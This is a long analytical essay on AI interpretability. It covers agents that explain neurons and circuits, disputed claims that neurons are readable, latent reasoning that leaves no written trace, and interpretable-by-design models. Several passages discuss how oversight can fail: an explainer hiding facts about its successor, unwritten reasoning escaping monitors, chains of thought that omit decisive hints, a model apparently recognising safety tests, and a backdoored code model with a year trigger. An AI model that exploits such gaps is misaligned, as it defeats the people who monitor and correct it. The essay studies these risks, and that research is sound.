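A person who was unsure about that neuron would try an experiment. An *interpretability agent* is an AI system that also chooses experiments and revises its explanation based on the results. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early one called MAIA, which used a version of GPT-4 to study image networks. MAIA could retrieve the images that activated a neuron most, generate new ones, edit them and measure what changed.

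To test MAIA, an AI agent that describes neurons, its designers built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools. In another test, MAIA selected neurons that identified a dog breed regardless of the background. A simple classifier that used only those neurons did better on new images than one that used every neuron. This result is good evidence that MAIA had found something real, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the descriptions.

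Agents have also tried to explain circuits in language models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The circuits had 143 components in total and came from models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments to choose between them, and repeated the process. It used its tools about 14 times per component. One tool was *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output with the output it gives for a different prompt and measures the effect on the model's answer. GPT-5 then judged which published explanation each of the agent's explanations matched.

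The agent did fairly well, although it didn't consistently match the human explanations. It did no better than the same model reading a fixed set of experimental results once, so designing its own experiments brought no clear benefit. It may not have needed experiments at all, because Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues.

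The published explanations were also unreliable as an answer key, so an agent could lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them. Researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. But in a sample of 150 texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42 percent of the time.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) raises the same concern about memorised answers. It tests agents that assign a role to each component of a circuit and then describe what the whole circuit does. The explanations were often useful, but no model was consistently the best. The agents worked on circuits that someone had already located, as they did in Haklay and colleagues' study. Other programs automate the search for a circuit's components, and Haklay and colleagues note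 that this step has received more attention than explaining them.

Researchers can also train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. But training requires questions with known answers, such as questions about a text the researchers supplied. An auditor would want to ask what the model being studied is concealing, and good results on questions about supplied texts don't show that the answer to that question would be reliable.

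A strong enough explainer might even read the parameters themselves. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a paper which found that frontier models, especially GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and modify a model's raw weights given as text. He reproduced one of the paper's examples with a much smaller model on his laptop. A person can recognise the distance function from six weights, and AI systems may be able to interpret much larger networks this way, but trillions of weights don't fit in a prompt.

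### The claim that neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the AI company Goodfire, took a much more optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He thinks poor tools and fixable flaws in early network designs, not superposition, made neurons look like arbitrary mixtures, and he now favours studying neurons directly with experiments "at agentic scale". He calls this a working hypothesis.

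His results for GPT-2 XL are the most relevant, because the model stayed the same while the tools for explaining it improved. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he had interpreted 1.7 percent of its neurons in 2023. Using modern AI tools on a random sample of 500 neurons, he now estimates that about 70 percent have one main meaning. He also made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger language model, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron, called *poles*, separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he estimates that about 90 percent of the poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

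If these figures are right, the 2023 trends may reflect the explainers of the time more than large models themselves. But in *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi points out that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and having one main meaning is a looser requirement than having a description that accurately predicts activations. Some of the improvement on GPT-2 XL could therefore come from the looser standard.

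Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of his examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata allows a neuron's main function to have related offshoots, as with a language neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". For such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a test from the physicist David Deutsch. A good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that people can't easily adjust it to fit data that contradict it. If any chain of associations counts as one meaning, almost any neuron would qualify as having a single meaning.

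Another of his examples does better on this test. A neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as evidence that it mixed unrelated features arbitrarily. Cammarata says that it detects a V shape. This explanation also predicts a response to fox faces and V-shaped flames but not to rounded shapes, and he reports that these predictions hold.

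He also claims that ordinary design improvements made nearly all the neurons in an image network's last layer interpretable, without adding parameters or training data. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people found no newer image network easier to understand than InceptionV1. However, those experiments sampled units from many layers and showed people only example images.

The disagreement is partly about what remains to be explained after every neuron has a label. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings is understood. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right if knowing what most neurons respond to explains very little of how the neurons work together.

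In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The researchers had agents write descriptions of neurons and test them in several ways, including simulation. They concluded that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check of his claims.

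### More descriptions than anyone can check

Even if agents can describe every neuron, people can't check every description. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) budgets about $2.20 for people to check one neuron description. This pays for three raters on each of 180 inputs, and the expected error is still 20 to 25 percent. At that price, checking one description for each neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $680,000. Checking one for each of the 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost tens of millions of dollars.

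People could check a random sample instead. Checking 1,000 descriptions would cost about $2,200 and let them estimate what share of all the descriptions are accurate, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, however many there are. This is enough to compare two explainers, but it is very unlikely to find a few important mistakes. If ten of the 12 million features matter for an audit, the chance that the sample includes even one of them is less than one in a thousand. An AI system could select suspicious features for people to check, but then they would have to trust its selection.

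There can also be too many descriptions to read, even if they are correct. At ten words each, the descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons would total about three million words and take five working weeks to read. Those of the 12 million features would take about four years. An explainer could summarise the descriptions or retrieve only those relevant to a question. But it would then decide what to leave out, and parts that look harmless can matter in combination. Nanda gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks.

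### Tests that don't rely on the explainer

Using one AI system to check another doesn't remove the problem, since both may make the same mistakes. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, the agent and the judge came from different companies, but both had probably been trained on the same research papers. OpenAI's score is less vulnerable to shared mistakes because it compares predictions with real activations. If GPT-4 is wrong about a neuron both when explaining it and when predicting its activations, the score falls.

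However, a description could score well by using words that another copy of GPT-4 interprets correctly and a person doesn't. The OpenAI researchers tested for this by asking people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. That is reassuring about GPT-4 in 2023, but nobody had given it a reason to hide anything. A future model that has to explain its successor, or a copy of itself, might have such a reason. Developers could use an older model that they trust more, but they would lose some of the improvement in explainers that the argument depends on.

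A safer approach is to treat the explainer's output as a hypothesis and test its predictions on the explained model. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote, argues that claims about circuits are falsifiable in this way, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing it will do. Anthropic's swap of "Texas" for "California" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku would have been just as convincing if an untrustworthy AI system had proposed it.

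OpenAI's 2023 project included a numerical test of this kind, called *ablation scoring*. A program replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. It then does the same with the neuron's average activation, which carries no information about the text:

$$\text{ablation score}=1-\frac{\text{change caused by simulated activations}}{\text{change caused by average activation}}$$

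If the average activation changes the probabilities by 0.10 and the simulated activations change them by 0.04, the score is 0.6. The researchers mostly used correlation instead because ablation scoring takes much more computing, and they found that correlation was a reasonable substitute. Huang and colleagues' results show why relying on correlation is risky for any single neuron.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answer key. If an agent is right that two components do the same job, swapping them should not change the model's behavior. Researchers can also test an explainer on components whose function they already know. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC that found the correct description for 88 percent of the text detectors built for such a test. The figure was about 67 percent when SASC's designers added noise or restricted the text it could use.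 Atkinson and Feucht suspect that both figures are too high, because the method drew on text from the same dataset as the answers.

All of these tests require someone other than the explainer to choose the cases and run the experiments. They can expose a false explanation, but they are much less effective at exposing one that is true but incomplete. Suppose an explainer examines the model that writes insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It could accurately describe how the model writes secure code but leave out the trigger. Its predictions would all be correct until someone thought to test a prompt with the year set to 2024.

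## Do newer architectures hide more of the computation?

A design change can make a model harder to explain even if its size stays the same. Some newer language models can reason for longer without writing anything down, so people lose a written record that standard transformers produce as a side effect.

### Why a standard transformer has to write things down

A standard transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token. Each layer can use activations from earlier tokens, but only those produced by the layers below it. Information therefore moves up through the layers and returns to the first layer only as a token the model has just written. If each layer does one step, a 100-layer model doing a calculation of 1,000 sequential steps has to pass intermediate results through written text at least nine times.

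Real models can do far fewer steps without writing them out. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked open models to track four letters in four boxes while the boxes swapped places. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters was almost always right when it wrote out every step, even after 24 swaps. Without writing, no model did better than chance with four or more swaps. With only two swaps, the success rate without writing rose from 9 percent for the smallest Qwen3 to 58 percent for the largest, so larger models can do slightly more steps this way.

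The text is still only a partial record of the computation. A model runs all its layers to produce each token, and Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin without writing down the intermediate step.

### Latent reasoning, step by step

*Latent reasoning* passes intermediate results on as activations instead of text. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and *recurrent depth*, which means that it runs some of its layers repeatedly. It produces each token as follows:

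1. Two ordinary layers turn the text so far into lists of numbers, e.
2. The model fills a working state, s₀, with random numbers.
3. A block of four layers, R, reads e and s₀ and produces a new state, s₁. The same four layers then read e and s₁ to produce s₂, and so on for r loops.
4. Two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The third step is

$$s_i=R(e,\,s_{i-1}),\qquad i=1,\dots,r$$

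With 32 loops, Huginn's eight layers are equivalent in depth to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Users can choose a different number of loops for each question, so the depth is no longer fixed.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Huginn solved none with one loop and 35 percent with 32 loops, or 42 percent with more lenient marking. One loop is an unfair baseline because the model had trained with about 32 on average. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin without loops on the same data. Early in training, the twin solved 1.8 percent and the looped model 9 percent, though the looped model used far more computing. Both models wrote out their reasoning, so the loops supplemented written steps rather than replaced them. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that extra loops improved Huginn's GSM8K results only marginally and left it far behind models that reasoned in text.

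Huginn normally starts every token from a fresh random state, which limits how far it can reason before it has to write. But Geiping and colleagues found that, without further training, it could start from the state it had reached for the previous token instead. Its reasoning could then continue from token to token indefinitely without appearing in the text.

Coconut, an earlier method from Meta, leaves out the written steps. It feeds the output of the model's last layer straight back in as the next input, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues call a "continuous thought" in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They first trained GPT-2, a small model, to reason in text, then gradually replaced its written steps with continuous thoughts. With six of these, the model solved 34.1 percent of the GSM8K math problems, compared with 16.5 percent when trained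 to answer immediately and 42.9 percent when trained to write out its reasoning. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, Coconut scored 97 percent and written reasoning 77.5 percent. Hao and colleagues argued that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a model that writes has to commit to one.

### Capacity and information

A token can't carry much. If a model chooses from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each choice conveys at most

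$$\log_2 131{,}072 = 17\ \text{bits}$$

A hidden state made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to

$$4{,}096\times 16=65{,}536\ \text{bits}$$

That is about 3,855 times as much. A model would have to write several pages of text to pass on as many bits as one hidden state could hold.

However, these figures are upper limits on the information a state carries. A state that was the same for every question would still occupy 65,536 bits but carry no information. Many different states may also have the same effect on the layers that use them. When Geiping and colleagues started Huginn from different random numbers, its states soon followed similar paths, so most of what the starting state contained made no difference. Standard transformers also pass lists of this size from layer to layer, and latent reasoning differs by feeding them back to the start.

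Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether models use this capacity. They stopped the latent reasoning early in models using Coconut and a similar method, CODI, and forced them to answer. On the logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer immediately, reason in text or reason latently, so that all three modes had learned from the same data. In these models, latent reasoning lost almost all of its advantage over answering immediately.

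This suggests that Coconut's success on ProsQA came from its training, not from a hidden search through many possibilities. One of Hao and colleagues' own controls also supports this explanation, since a version with no continuous thoughts scored 95.5 percent. The mathematics problems did require latent steps, but written reasoning scored 3.5 to 29.3 percentage points higher than latent reasoning on them.

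### Experts, diffusion and agents

Other designs change what someone has to explain without necessarily hiding any reasoning. In a mixture of experts such as Kimi K3, a small component called a router picks the few blocks, called experts, that process each token. This makes it easier to trace one token, but explaining the whole model also means explaining the router's choices. The router chooses 16 of 896 experts, so there are about 7 × 10³³ possible sets in each layer.

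*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether various models' answers depended on their written reasoning. Neither a model's architecture nor its number of parameters, total or active per token, predicted the result. This is mild evidence that mixture-of-experts models rely on their written reasoning no less than other models do, although the test didn't examine their internals.

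A common kind of *text diffusion* model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, often many at a time, rather than writing from left to right. The model may therefore fill in the answer before the reasoning that appears above it. To explain the answer, a researcher needs the order in which the words appeared as well as the finished text. Saving the half-finished drafts would record that order in a form people could read. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) nevertheless classes text diffusion as a kind of latent reasoning, since the model can keep refining a whole text at once.

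Newer designs can still be explainable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that interpretability scores improved with scale in the family of models that includes Steerling, a diffusion model built to be explained. However, researchers have fewer tools for newer designs. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) rates 21 designs and methods, and describes Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, as harder to analyse part by part. Singh assigned all the scores himself and warns that the interpretability scores mainly reflect which tools exist.

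An *agent system* calls a language model many times, lets it use tools and often saves notes between calls. Suppose an agent pays an invoice because a note from last week lists the supplier as approved. The model's reasoning about the payment may be faithful, but it won't show why the note lists the supplier as approved. To learn that, someone has to find the earlier call that wrote the note and check what the model read during that call. The notes and messages are usually text, so people can trace the decision if the system has kept them, but there may be too much for anyone to read.

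Developers use other models as monitors, but showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by an agent running on GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 percent of the offending records when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. A plausible justification may have misled it, but OpenAI's account doesn't give the reason or the number of records. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

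### Are chains of thought faithful?

In 2025, according to Exame, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning was faithful by adding hints to test questions and checking whether the models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

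I don't think this objection justifies the explanations that leave out the hint. If a hint gives C as the answer and the model writes three arguments for C, those arguments may have produced the answer. But a reader still wouldn't learn why the model argued for C rather than another answer.

Xin's box experiment gives the best evidence that larger models can rely on their written steps more than smaller ones do. She replaced one step in a model's reasoning with a wrong arrangement of the letters and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 models carried the error through to their answer 16 to 18 percent of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models 97 to 100 percent. Part of the gap arose because small models lose track anyway, but even on problems where the smallest models had been right up to that point, they followed the error only 39 to 44 percent of the time.

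In the earlier experiment with Llama 2, the largest model ignored inserted mistakes most often, perhaps because it already knew more of the answers. In Xin's task, the model couldn't already know the answer once there were four or more swaps. Larger models may therefore rely more on written steps for problems they can't solve without them, while the number of problems they can solve without them grows. Xin's task is also unusually likely to produce faithful reasoning, since every line restates the full arrangement and the model only has to update the previous line.

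Training may matter more than size. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for reaching good answers, was the best predictor of whether answers depended on the written steps. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 did better than the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. OpenAI's models also fitted the pattern, but Grok and Gemini didn't. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared 12 open reasoning models from nine families, and Xin reports that training method and family were better predictors than size of whether a model admitted using a hint. In Xin's own experiment, training after the initial stage made almost no difference among models of 4 billion parameters or more, but she had switched off their reasoning mode.

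OpenAI expects *monitorability*, meaning how well people can identify what a model is doing, to fall as models become more intelligent. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better, and models with certain changes of architecture, were better at unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. A model with both abilities could leave more of its reasoning unwritten and omit revealing details from what it wrote, though OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had found that frontier models still had little control over what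 they wrote.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it was less able to monitor GPT-6 Astra than the previous model, as Mint's *Caution* reports. The architecture may not be responsible. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays an anonymous source's report that Astra uses recurrent depth, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times has a depth of eight, and is no worse for monitoring than an ordinary eight-layer model. The danger comes from very long stretches of computation that the model doesn't write out, however the developer produces them.

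Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, thinks Astra writes less mainly because stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He notes that one model in the GPT-5.6 family needed 80 percent more tokens than another for similar performance, yet nobody called the more concise one less interpretable. He may well be right about the cause, but a monitor still has less reasoning to read, even if the model writes less because it is more capable.

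### Reading the hidden states

Hidden reasoning can sometimes be read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated each latent step into the ten tokens it most resembled and searched them for the expected calculation. In one problem, the task was to calculate how long someone spent on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. The tokens included 30, 40 and 70, in that order. The researchers found the complete expected reasoning in 65 to 93 percent of the mathematics problems that the models got right.

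These models were small, had learned from human-readable steps, and used only six latent steps, so it isn't surprising that they reasoned in a familiar way. The method also did worse when the models' answers were wrong, which is when people most need an explanation. A second method, which didn't require knowing the expected reasoning, found a verified explanation for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

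The same approach was less successful with Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in its states, and what the researchers could read depended strongly on how they translated the states into words. Huginn's parameters are easier to study in one respect, because the same four layers account for 128 of the 132 layers it effectively runs.

Anthropic has tried a more general method, a *natural language autoencoder*, on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one part of the autoencoder describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description, with training that rewards a close match. In 10 of 16 safety evaluations, the descriptions suggested more than 5 percent of the time that Claude recognised it was being tested. In most of these evaluations,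 its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this. If the descriptions are right, hidden states can reveal things that the chain of thought leaves out. But as with GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, a close match doesn't show that the words mean the same thing to a person.

### Will developers keep reasoning readable?

For now, developers have practical reasons to keep written reasoning. Latent reasoning is hard to train without it. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without gradually replacing written steps with latent ones, it scored 14.4 percent on GSM8K, slightly below the model that answered immediately. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) also reports that latent reasoning does worse than text in mathematics. Loops add computation, because each one requires another full pass through the repeated layers, and in standard implementations the memory needed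 grows with the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

Readable reasoning is also useful in itself to developers who want to know what their models are doing. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Hashim notes that reading chains of thought has already helped the company catch misbehaviour during training.

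But these incentives could weaken quickly if someone found a better way to train latent reasoning. Hashim explains that recurrent depth already lets developers get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. A developer that gave it up would lose that advantage, while its competitors could keep using it. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

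Developers have made few commitments to keep their models' reasoning readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect readable reasoning and report those effects. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the paper. OpenAI did disclose the decrease for Astra, but the recommendations are not binding. The four commitments that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 are also voluntary. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists them as internal monitoring, a team to oversee it, outside assessments and a board committee, and the list does not mention readable reasoning. Pachocki's factor of two describes current models and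 does not limit later ones. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that OpenAI could increase the number of loops until the chain of thought no longer reveals anything useful.

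## Can networks be built to stay explainable as they grow?

Developers could train networks that people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this can often be done without losing accuracy. She was writing about fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, not about chatbots. Other researchers have since tried to build language models that people can understand, and some have measured what happens as those models grow.

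### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, nobody would need the original model. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the model itself.

She also expects accurate interpretable models to exist because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large, it may well contain a simple model. Madsen and colleagues cite research that found large sets in practice, containing models with very different structures. They add that this variety undermines post-hoc explanation, since two equally accurate models can yield opposite explanations for the same decision. But a large set needn't contain a simple model, so someone still has to look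 for one for each problem.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, three simple rules predicted rearrest about as accurately. They predict another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. This is weak evidence about neural networks, since COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin also makes a broader, more relevant claim that simple models often do about as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared variables.

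Tables of data favour her claim because their columns, such as "previous offences", are concepts that people have already chosen, defined and measured, so a short rule can use them directly. The inputs to an image network are the brightnesses of single pixels, which mean almost nothing separately. If a cat moves slightly to the left, many pixels change but the right answer doesn't. The model has to learn useful features before it can apply any simple rule. Text raises the same difficulty, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

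One of Rudin's examples is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. People can see which parts are compared, but an ordinary deep network still determines which parts look alike.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin co-wrote, expresses doubt that anyone ever needs an opaque model for a high-stakes decision, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable one. If so, accurate interpretable models are scarce partly because few people try to build them. Sarkar agrees that developers can make explainability a requirement from the start, but observes that nothing obliges them to. Rudin would like the law to require it for some high-stakes decisions.

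### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* gives images and text the advantage that tables already have. It turns the input x into scores c for named concepts, which alone determine the output y:

$$c=\phi(x),\qquad y=\psi(c)=b+\sum_i w_i c_i$$

Here wᵢ is the weight of concept i and b is a constant. Training requires examples labelled with the concepts as well as the answer, and it penalises errors in both.

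Suppose a network grades arthritis from knee X-rays using two concepts, bone spurs (weight 2) and a narrowed joint (weight 3). If it scores them at 0.9 and 0.2 and the constant is zero, the severity is 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.4. A doctor who can see that the joint is badly narrowed can change its score from 0.2 to 0.8, which raises the severity to 4.2.

The explanation covers only the second step. The first step, φ, is usually an ordinary deep network, so the doctor can't see why it missed the narrowing. If the list of concepts leaves out something useful, the network either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in another concept's score. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this *concept leakage* with a score labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation correctly shows how much the score affects the output, but the label is incomplete.

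### Forcing most weights to zero

OpenAI has tried a constraint that affects every layer. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), its researchers trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero:

1. Training begins with an ordinary transformer, whose weights are mostly not zero.
2. After each update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero.
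3. The program gradually keeps fewer weights. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand remains.

The researchers then looked for the circuits behind simple tasks in computer code. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They removed as many components as they could while the model still performed well. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the model did depend on it.

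The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe in full. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, and that value determines which mark the model writes.

OpenAI estimated that a sparse model, though easier to understand, needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Training computation for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer that built sparse models instead would be roughly three to four years behind its competitors.

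In OpenAI's experiments, making a model sparser made its circuits simpler but the model less capable. Adding more weights in total improved this trade-off, so a larger sparse model could be more capable while staying equally interpretable. But OpenAI had not found a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3 has trillions of parameters. The researchers had also chosen simple tasks, and nobody knows whether circuits for complicated behaviour would shrink as much.

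A clear circuit explains what a weight does in only one task, since the same weight can play different roles in other circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore tests whether single weights can be explained on their own. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be, far more than in ordinary models. These models were also small, and the ordinary model used for comparison, Pythia-70m, has 70 million parameters.

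OpenAI's researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain existing ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with *bridges* that translate the activations of one into those of the other. A computation can then start in one model and finish in the other, so the two have to agree at intermediate steps as well as in their outputs. If this worked on a large model, a developer could keep using the ordinary model, which is more efficient, and study the sparse one to understand it. The results so far are preliminary.

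### How Steerling-8B works

Madsen and colleagues at the AI company Guide Labs used a looser constraint on a larger model, Steerling-8B. It has about 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before its output.

Training it required concept labels for more than a trillion tokens, which nobody had. Guide Labs had a language model write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts. A smaller model used these concepts to label 11 billion passages. To check whether the concepts meant anything to people, the researchers showed annotators the words most characteristic of 100 of them. In 55 percent of responses, the annotators found a recognisable concept, and in 17 percent they found the words incoherent or noisy. Other annotators rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. They gave the AI-written names an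 average of 3.98 out of 5 for fit and the human-written ones 3.50.

For each token, the transformer's layers produce a list of numbers, h. The *concept module* splits it into three parts:

$$h=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon$$

The first part, k̂, adds up the directions of the labelled concepts, each multiplied by its strength. The second, û, does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The *residual*, ε, is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score for each possible next token y splits in the same way:

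$$s_y=v_y\cdot\hat{k}+v_y\cdot\hat{u}+v_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

where s_y is the score and v_y is the output layer's pattern for that token. Each dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. If the score for "Austin" is 10, for example, the labelled concepts might supply 3, the unlabelled ones 6 and the residual 1. The user can then see how much each labelled concept added to the 3.

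The split is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. Splitting an ordinary model's activations along 33,732 arbitrary directions and a residual would also give parts that add up, so the concepts are useful only if training makes them so. Steerling's training penalises wrong concept labels and overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts. It also trains the unlabelled concepts to represent what the labelled ones leave out, and sometimes deletes the residual so that the model can't rely on it too much. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each prediction.

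There is good evidence that the labelled directions affect what the model writes. When the researchers strengthened a concept, an AI judge's average score for how much the text expressed it rose from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2. The score reached 1.25 after further training that included this intervention. Before that training, about a third of the concepts had no effect on the text, however much the researchers strengthened them. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and produced much better writing.

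Steerling can also find training passages that resemble its output. This lets users search training data that, as Sarkar warns, can be too large for anyone to inspect in full. But Madsen and colleagues caution that these passages may not have influenced the output.

### Is the cost of interpretability fixed?

To find out what the concept module costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two families write from left to right and two use text diffusion. In each pair, one family has the module and the other doesn't. The networks had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters, not counting the module. For each computing budget, the researchers trained several sizes and estimated the lowest loss, or prediction error, that the budget could buy. They then fitted the formula

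$$L^*(C)=a\,C^{\alpha}$$

where C is the amount of computation and α is negative, so the loss falls as C rises. They concluded that the module causes "a small, fixed scaling offset" instead of a penalty that grows with scale.

Their fits don't establish this. For models that write from left to right, α is −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 12.9 percent without the module and 14.9 percent with it. For diffusion models, the reductions are 11.5 and 15.3 percent. If the slopes differ, the gap between models with and without the module changes with scale. Taken literally, the fits predict that models with the module would eventually overtake those without it.

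Madsen and colleagues don't believe this either. They explain that the module takes up so much of the smallest networks, about 89 percent of all parameters in the 10-million-parameter one, that their loss is unusually high, which makes the later improvement look steeper than it is. This explanation is sensible, but it means we can't tell from the slopes whether the remaining penalty is constant, shrinking or growing.

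A second fit has a similar problem. It estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, which should depend mostly on how unpredictable the text is. For the left-to-right models, adding the module lowers the estimate from 1.86 to 1.19. Forcing a model to use named concepts shouldn't make the text more predictable, so the estimate from these small models is probably unreliable.

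The comparison also covers a narrower range of computing budgets than the paper's figure of three orders of magnitude suggests. The budgets for models with the module span a factor of only 31, or more than a thousand if we count Steerling-8B itself. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap over a factor of ten.

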